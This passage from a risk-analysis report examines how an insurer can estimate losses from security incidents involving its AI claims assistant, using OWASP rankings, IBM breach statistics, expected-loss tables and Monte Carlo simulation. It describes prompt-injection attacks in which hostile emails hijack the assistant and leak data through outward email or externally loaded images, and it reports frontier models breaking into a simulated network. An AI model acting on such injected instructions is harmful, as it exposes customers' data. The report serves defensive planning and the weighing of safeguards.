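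An organisation's own mistakes are even less likely to appear in a vulnerability database. SC Media reports that OWASP's review of incidents from early 2026 traced many risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws. If the insurer gives its assistant too much access, that isn't a bug in any product, so there is nothing to record.

Estimates also depend on labelling. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) started with 295 security advisories on GitHub that mentioned language-model components. The advisories have no field that shows whether a model played any part in the flaw, so two of the researchers read a random 100 of the relevant ones and labelled them by hand, using OWASP's 2025 categories. The last column below gives their counts, which add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received several labels.

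| Risk | OWASP rank, 2026 | OWASP rank, 2025 | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway computing cost) | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | 8 | 7 | 0 |
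| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | 12 |

Prompt injection was the third most common label, which is hard to reconcile with a ranking outside the top ten. One possible reason is that injections usually occur with other flaws. Ten of the 18 also involved excessive agency, and ten involved improper output handling, so a classifier that chose a single label could easily have put them under another one. The sample is small, so the true share could be about 11% to 27%, and it covers flaws in open-source software rather than attacks on companies.

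Misinformation did not appear, and Shifat and colleagues suspect this reflects how people report problems. A wrong answer is not a fault in the code, and Huwyler points out that the usual vulnerability databases don't track invented facts. Misinformation's high place in OWASP's record therefore probably comes almost entirely from the harm database. If so, its position relative to prompt injection depends heavily on how many entries OWASP took from each source.

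It is also possible that few criminals have been trying. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google researchers who searched billions of public web pages for prompt injections and found mostly pranks and experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Google, pages that only discuss prompt injection caused an overwhelming number of false alarms. The search did not cover email, which is what the insurer's assistant reads.

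On present evidence, incomplete recording explains the low count better than strong defences do, although both may contribute. Suppliers could largely settle the question by publishing how many injections their filters block. Many blocked attempts and few successes would support OWASP's position.

### What IBM's percentages are shares of

IBM's figures come from interviews about breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Journalists and law firms often repeat the percentages without saying what they are percentages of. The counts below are estimates calculated from the published percentages.

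| Figure | Share of what | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 21% had a breach that targeted AI models or applications | All 602 | 126 |
| 92% lacked proper AI access controls | Those 126 | 116 |
| 27% named compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins as the cause | Probably those 126 | 34 |
| 27% named cloud misconfiguration | Probably those 126 | 34 |
| 43% had an incident involving shadow AI | Probably all 602 | 259 |
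| One in four involved an attacker who used AI | Malicious breaches only | Not published |

The 21% figure comes from Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), which gives 13% for the year before. Organisations also had more AI systems that could be attacked, so the rise does not show that each system became more dangerous.

Joos writes that about one in five affected companies were breached through an interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. IBM (2026) gives 27% for interfaces, connected applications and plug-ins together, and also 27% for misconfigured cloud services. IBM's own figures are better to use, as Joos may have confused them with the share of organisations that had such a breach, which was one in five. The two 27% shares can be added to give 54% only if each organisation named a single cause.

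It is less clear what the 43% for shadow AI measures. Cycode, a security company, gives it as a share of breached organisations, whereas Cybersecurity Dive called it a share of security incidents. These could be the same if the study covered one breach per organisation, but an organisation might also have reported a shadow AI incident unrelated to its breach. Baker Donelson adds that such incidents cost "$5.39 million versus $4.63 million". The lower figure is probably the previous year's cost, not the cost of breaches without shadow AI, because Baker Donelson's preceding sentence compares 2026 with 2025.

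Simple arithmetic can test some of the other figures. Joos reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents with an AI component and $4.70 million for those without. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. If the two groups together make up the whole study, the share s with an AI component must satisfy

5.33s + 4.70(1 − s) = 4.99

which gives s = 46%. That is more than twice the 21% whose AI systems were the target, so the "AI component" group must include something else, perhaps shadow AI. The difference of $0.63 million is therefore not the extra cost of an attack on an AI system.

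A similar check works for attacks made with AI, which cost $6.04 million on average, against $5.03 million for attacks without it. Both numbers are higher than the overall average, so the comparison must leave out some cheaper breaches. These are probably the accidental ones, since IBM says that AI featured in one in four *malicious* breaches. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches, when it is the average for those in which the attacker used AI. An insurer should leave this figure out when estimating the potential losses from its claims assistant.

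The $0.63 million gap between the AI group and the other group is the right figure to use, but it could reflect where the organisations are based. The average American breach cost $11.5 million. If breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.3 million, an American share nine percentage points higher in the AI group would be enough to produce the whole gap. IBM also reports averages of $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection. Each average is based on some fraction of about 126 organisations, so a couple of expensive American cases could change it substantially.

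The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches. Security Management reports that the breaches studied involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records. That range excludes a claims handler pasting one customer's medical report into a chatbot, as well as the theft of a national insurer's whole database.

### Why breached organisations can't show what prevents breaches

Of the organisations with a breach that targeted their AI, 92% lacked proper access controls. This doesn't establish that the missing controls caused the breaches, as many readers assume, because the study has no figure for how many organisations without a breach also lacked them.

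Of the organisations that suffered a breach, 92% lacked controls, but how much this raised their risk depends on how many organisations lacked controls overall. If 92% of all organisations lacked them, a breach was equally likely with or without controls. If only half did, an organisation without controls was more than eleven times as likely to suffer a breach as one with them (0.92 ÷ 0.50, divided by 0.08 ÷ 0.50).

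The other organisations in the study are a poor substitute for the missing comparison group. They are in the study because something else went wrong, and some may have had little AI to control. IBM's statement that 40% of all participants used access controls on AI implies that roughly half of those whose AI was not attacked lacked them, but for these reasons the figure is weaker evidence for controls than it looks.

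Selecting only breached organisations can even create a link where none exists. Suppose weak AI controls and weak email security are unrelated across all companies, and either can lead to a breach. Among the breached companies, those with good email security must have been breached another way, so they will have weak AI controls more often than average. A researcher studying only this group might conclude that companies with good email security tend to have weak AI controls.

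Year-on-year changes are also hard to interpret. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put the share without proper controls at 97%. The fall to 92% could be progress, but the group includes so few organisations that it could easily be chance.

A better study would match each breached organisation with several similar ones that had no breach, and ask all of them which controls they had on a particular date. Until then, the best argument for access controls is that without them, anyone who finds a system can get into it, as cases like DeepSeek's open database show.

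### Adding up expected losses

Since no published figure gives the insurer its own risk, it has to make an estimate. It can multiply frequency by cost for each kind of event and add up the results:

expected yearly loss = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

where f is the expected number of events a year and c the average cost of one. The figures below are invented, and in dollars to make them comparable with IBM's.

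| Event | Expected number a year | Average cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email hijacks the assistant | 200 emails × 0.1% success = 0.2 | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Staff leak data to an outside AI tool | 0.5 | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| The assistant makes a serious error unprompted | 0.4 | $0.25 million | $0.1 million |
| Total | | | $0.9 million |

The rarest event accounts for two-thirds of the total, so the insurer might start there. (It can't take the 0.5 for staff leaks from Verizon's survey, which counts people who use AI tools and not people who leak data through them.)

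Suppose the security team proposes two alternative safeguards against hostile email. One is a filter that would cut the success rate by 80%. The other would stop the insurer's assistant from sending email outside the company, so that a hijacked assistant has far fewer ways to get data out. Just as many attacks would succeed, but each would cost 90% less. The 0.1% success rate is a guess, so the table also shows the results if the true rate is 1%.

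| Safeguard | Yearly loss if 0.1% of emails succeed | Yearly loss if 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| Filter | $0.12 million | $1.2 million |
| No outward email | $0.06 million | $0.6 million |
| Both | $0.012 million | $0.12 million |

In both columns, removing outward email leaves half as much loss as using the filter. The success rate multiplies every entry equally, so the insurer does not need to know the rate to tell which safeguard leaves the smaller loss.

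The success rate affects which safeguard is worth buying once their prices are included. If the assistant can't send email, handlers have to send its letters themselves. Suppose this costs $200,000 a year more than the filter. At a 0.1% success rate, the restriction saves only $60,000 more than the filter, so the filter is the better buy. At 1%, the restriction saves $600,000 more, so it is the better choice by a wide margin. The value of a second safeguard also depends on the first. If the assistant already can't send email, adding the filter saves $48,000 a year at the lower rate and $480,000 at the higher one.

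The insurer can narrow down the rate by testing. If it plants 300 harmless instructions in test emails and the assistant follows none of them, the true rate is unlikely to be 1% or more, because a rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of producing that result. The insurer would need to plant about 3,000 instructions to rule out a rate of 0.1% in the same way. Either result applies only to attacks similar to the planted instructions.

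The other inputs are also uncertain. A filter that stops 80% of known attacks may stop only 40% of those from an attacker who adapts, which would raise the loss with the filter from $0.12 million to $0.36 million. The $6 million in the last column is probably too high, because it assumes two successful attacks a year. If the insurer closed the gap after the first, the figure would be about $2.6 million, which is $3 million times the 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

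### Rare large losses

An average cost of $3 million could mean that every successful attack costs about that much. It could also mean that nine attacks in ten cost $0.5 million, because the insurer notices quickly, and the tenth costs $25.5 million, because the thief gets the whole claims database. The expected yearly loss is $0.6 million in both cases, but only the second could bankrupt the insurer.

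Rare losses also make past records misleading. With 0.2 successful attacks a year, a $25.5 million loss happens about once in fifty years, so ten years of records have an 82% chance of containing none. An insurer relying on such records would count only the small losses and expect to lose about $0.09 million a year, when the true figure is $0.6 million. Such losses are called heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme events make up much of the total. IBM's averages also leave out these extreme losses, because its sample stops at breaches of 115,380 records.

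Simulation is one way to account for rare losses. Huwyler recommends a common form, Monte Carlo simulation, for AI risks. The insurer enters ranges instead of single numbers. A program then simulates a year: it picks a success rate from the range, draws a number of successful attacks, draws a cost for each, and adds up the costs. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times, and the insurer looks at the spread of yearly totals.

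A very simple version, for hostile email only, has two equally likely success rates (0.1% and 1%) and the two costs above. With enough repetitions, the results settle at these values:

| | No safeguard | Filter | No outward email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $3.3 million | $0.66 million | $0.33 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 48% | 82% | 48% |
| Chance of losing $25 million or more in a year | 10% | 2% | Almost 0 |

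The restriction looks twice as good as the filter on averages alone, but the last row shows a bigger difference. The filter gives the insurer more years without an incident, but about one year in fifty still brings a loss that could close the company. The restriction doesn't reduce how often attacks succeed, but it limits the worst loss to around $2.5 million. A manager who judged the two safeguards by the number of incidents would choose the filter, while the insurer's owners would probably prefer the restriction, even at an extra $200,000 a year.

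This result depends on the assumption that removing outward email also cuts the largest losses by 90%. If the assistant's chat window still loads images from outside addresses, a thief may be able to take the whole database that way, and the near-zero figure in the table would be wrong. Running a simulation can't reveal a mistake like that. The charts also look impressive even when the ranges behind them are guesses, so the insurer should record who chose each range and why.

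A full version would include staff leaks and the assistant's errors. It should also account for links between the three kinds of event, since a rushed launch can make all of them more likely in the same year.

The insurer would benefit most from a better estimate of the success rate. Raising that rate from 0.1% to 1% adds $5.4 million to the expected loss without safeguards, while varying the frequency of staff leaks from 0.25 to 1 a year changes the total by only $0.3 million. The insurer would therefore learn more from a week of planted test emails than from another staff survey.

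### When attackers' tools improve

All these estimates assume that next year will resemble the years the data cover. IBM's study ends in February 2026, and attackers' tools have improved greatly since then. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test network had no active defenders, the developer's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company would be harder to break into.

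The institute (AISI) also measures the length of the security tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take people. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that it was doubling every eight months. Criminals can't always use the newest models, but AISI found that two freely available models matched leading closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

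Based on these figures, an attack that once needed a skilled team may soon need only a small budget, which could increase both the number of attempts and their success rate. But longer tasks don't lead directly to more attacks on insurers, because thieves still have to choose a target and turn stolen data into money, and developers use the same advances to make models resist injection.

Estimates of attack frequency can quickly go out of date. Google's count of malicious web pages grew by 32% in three months, and would triple in a year if that growth continued. If hostile emails grew at the same pace, the insurer's 200 would become about 600, and its expected loss would rise from $0.6 million to $1.8 million even if its own systems stayed the same. The filter would reduce that loss to $0.36 million if it still stopped 80% of the attacks, and removing outward email would reduce it to $0.18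 million. The insurer should therefore redo the estimate every few months and check whether each safeguard would still be enough if attempts tripled.
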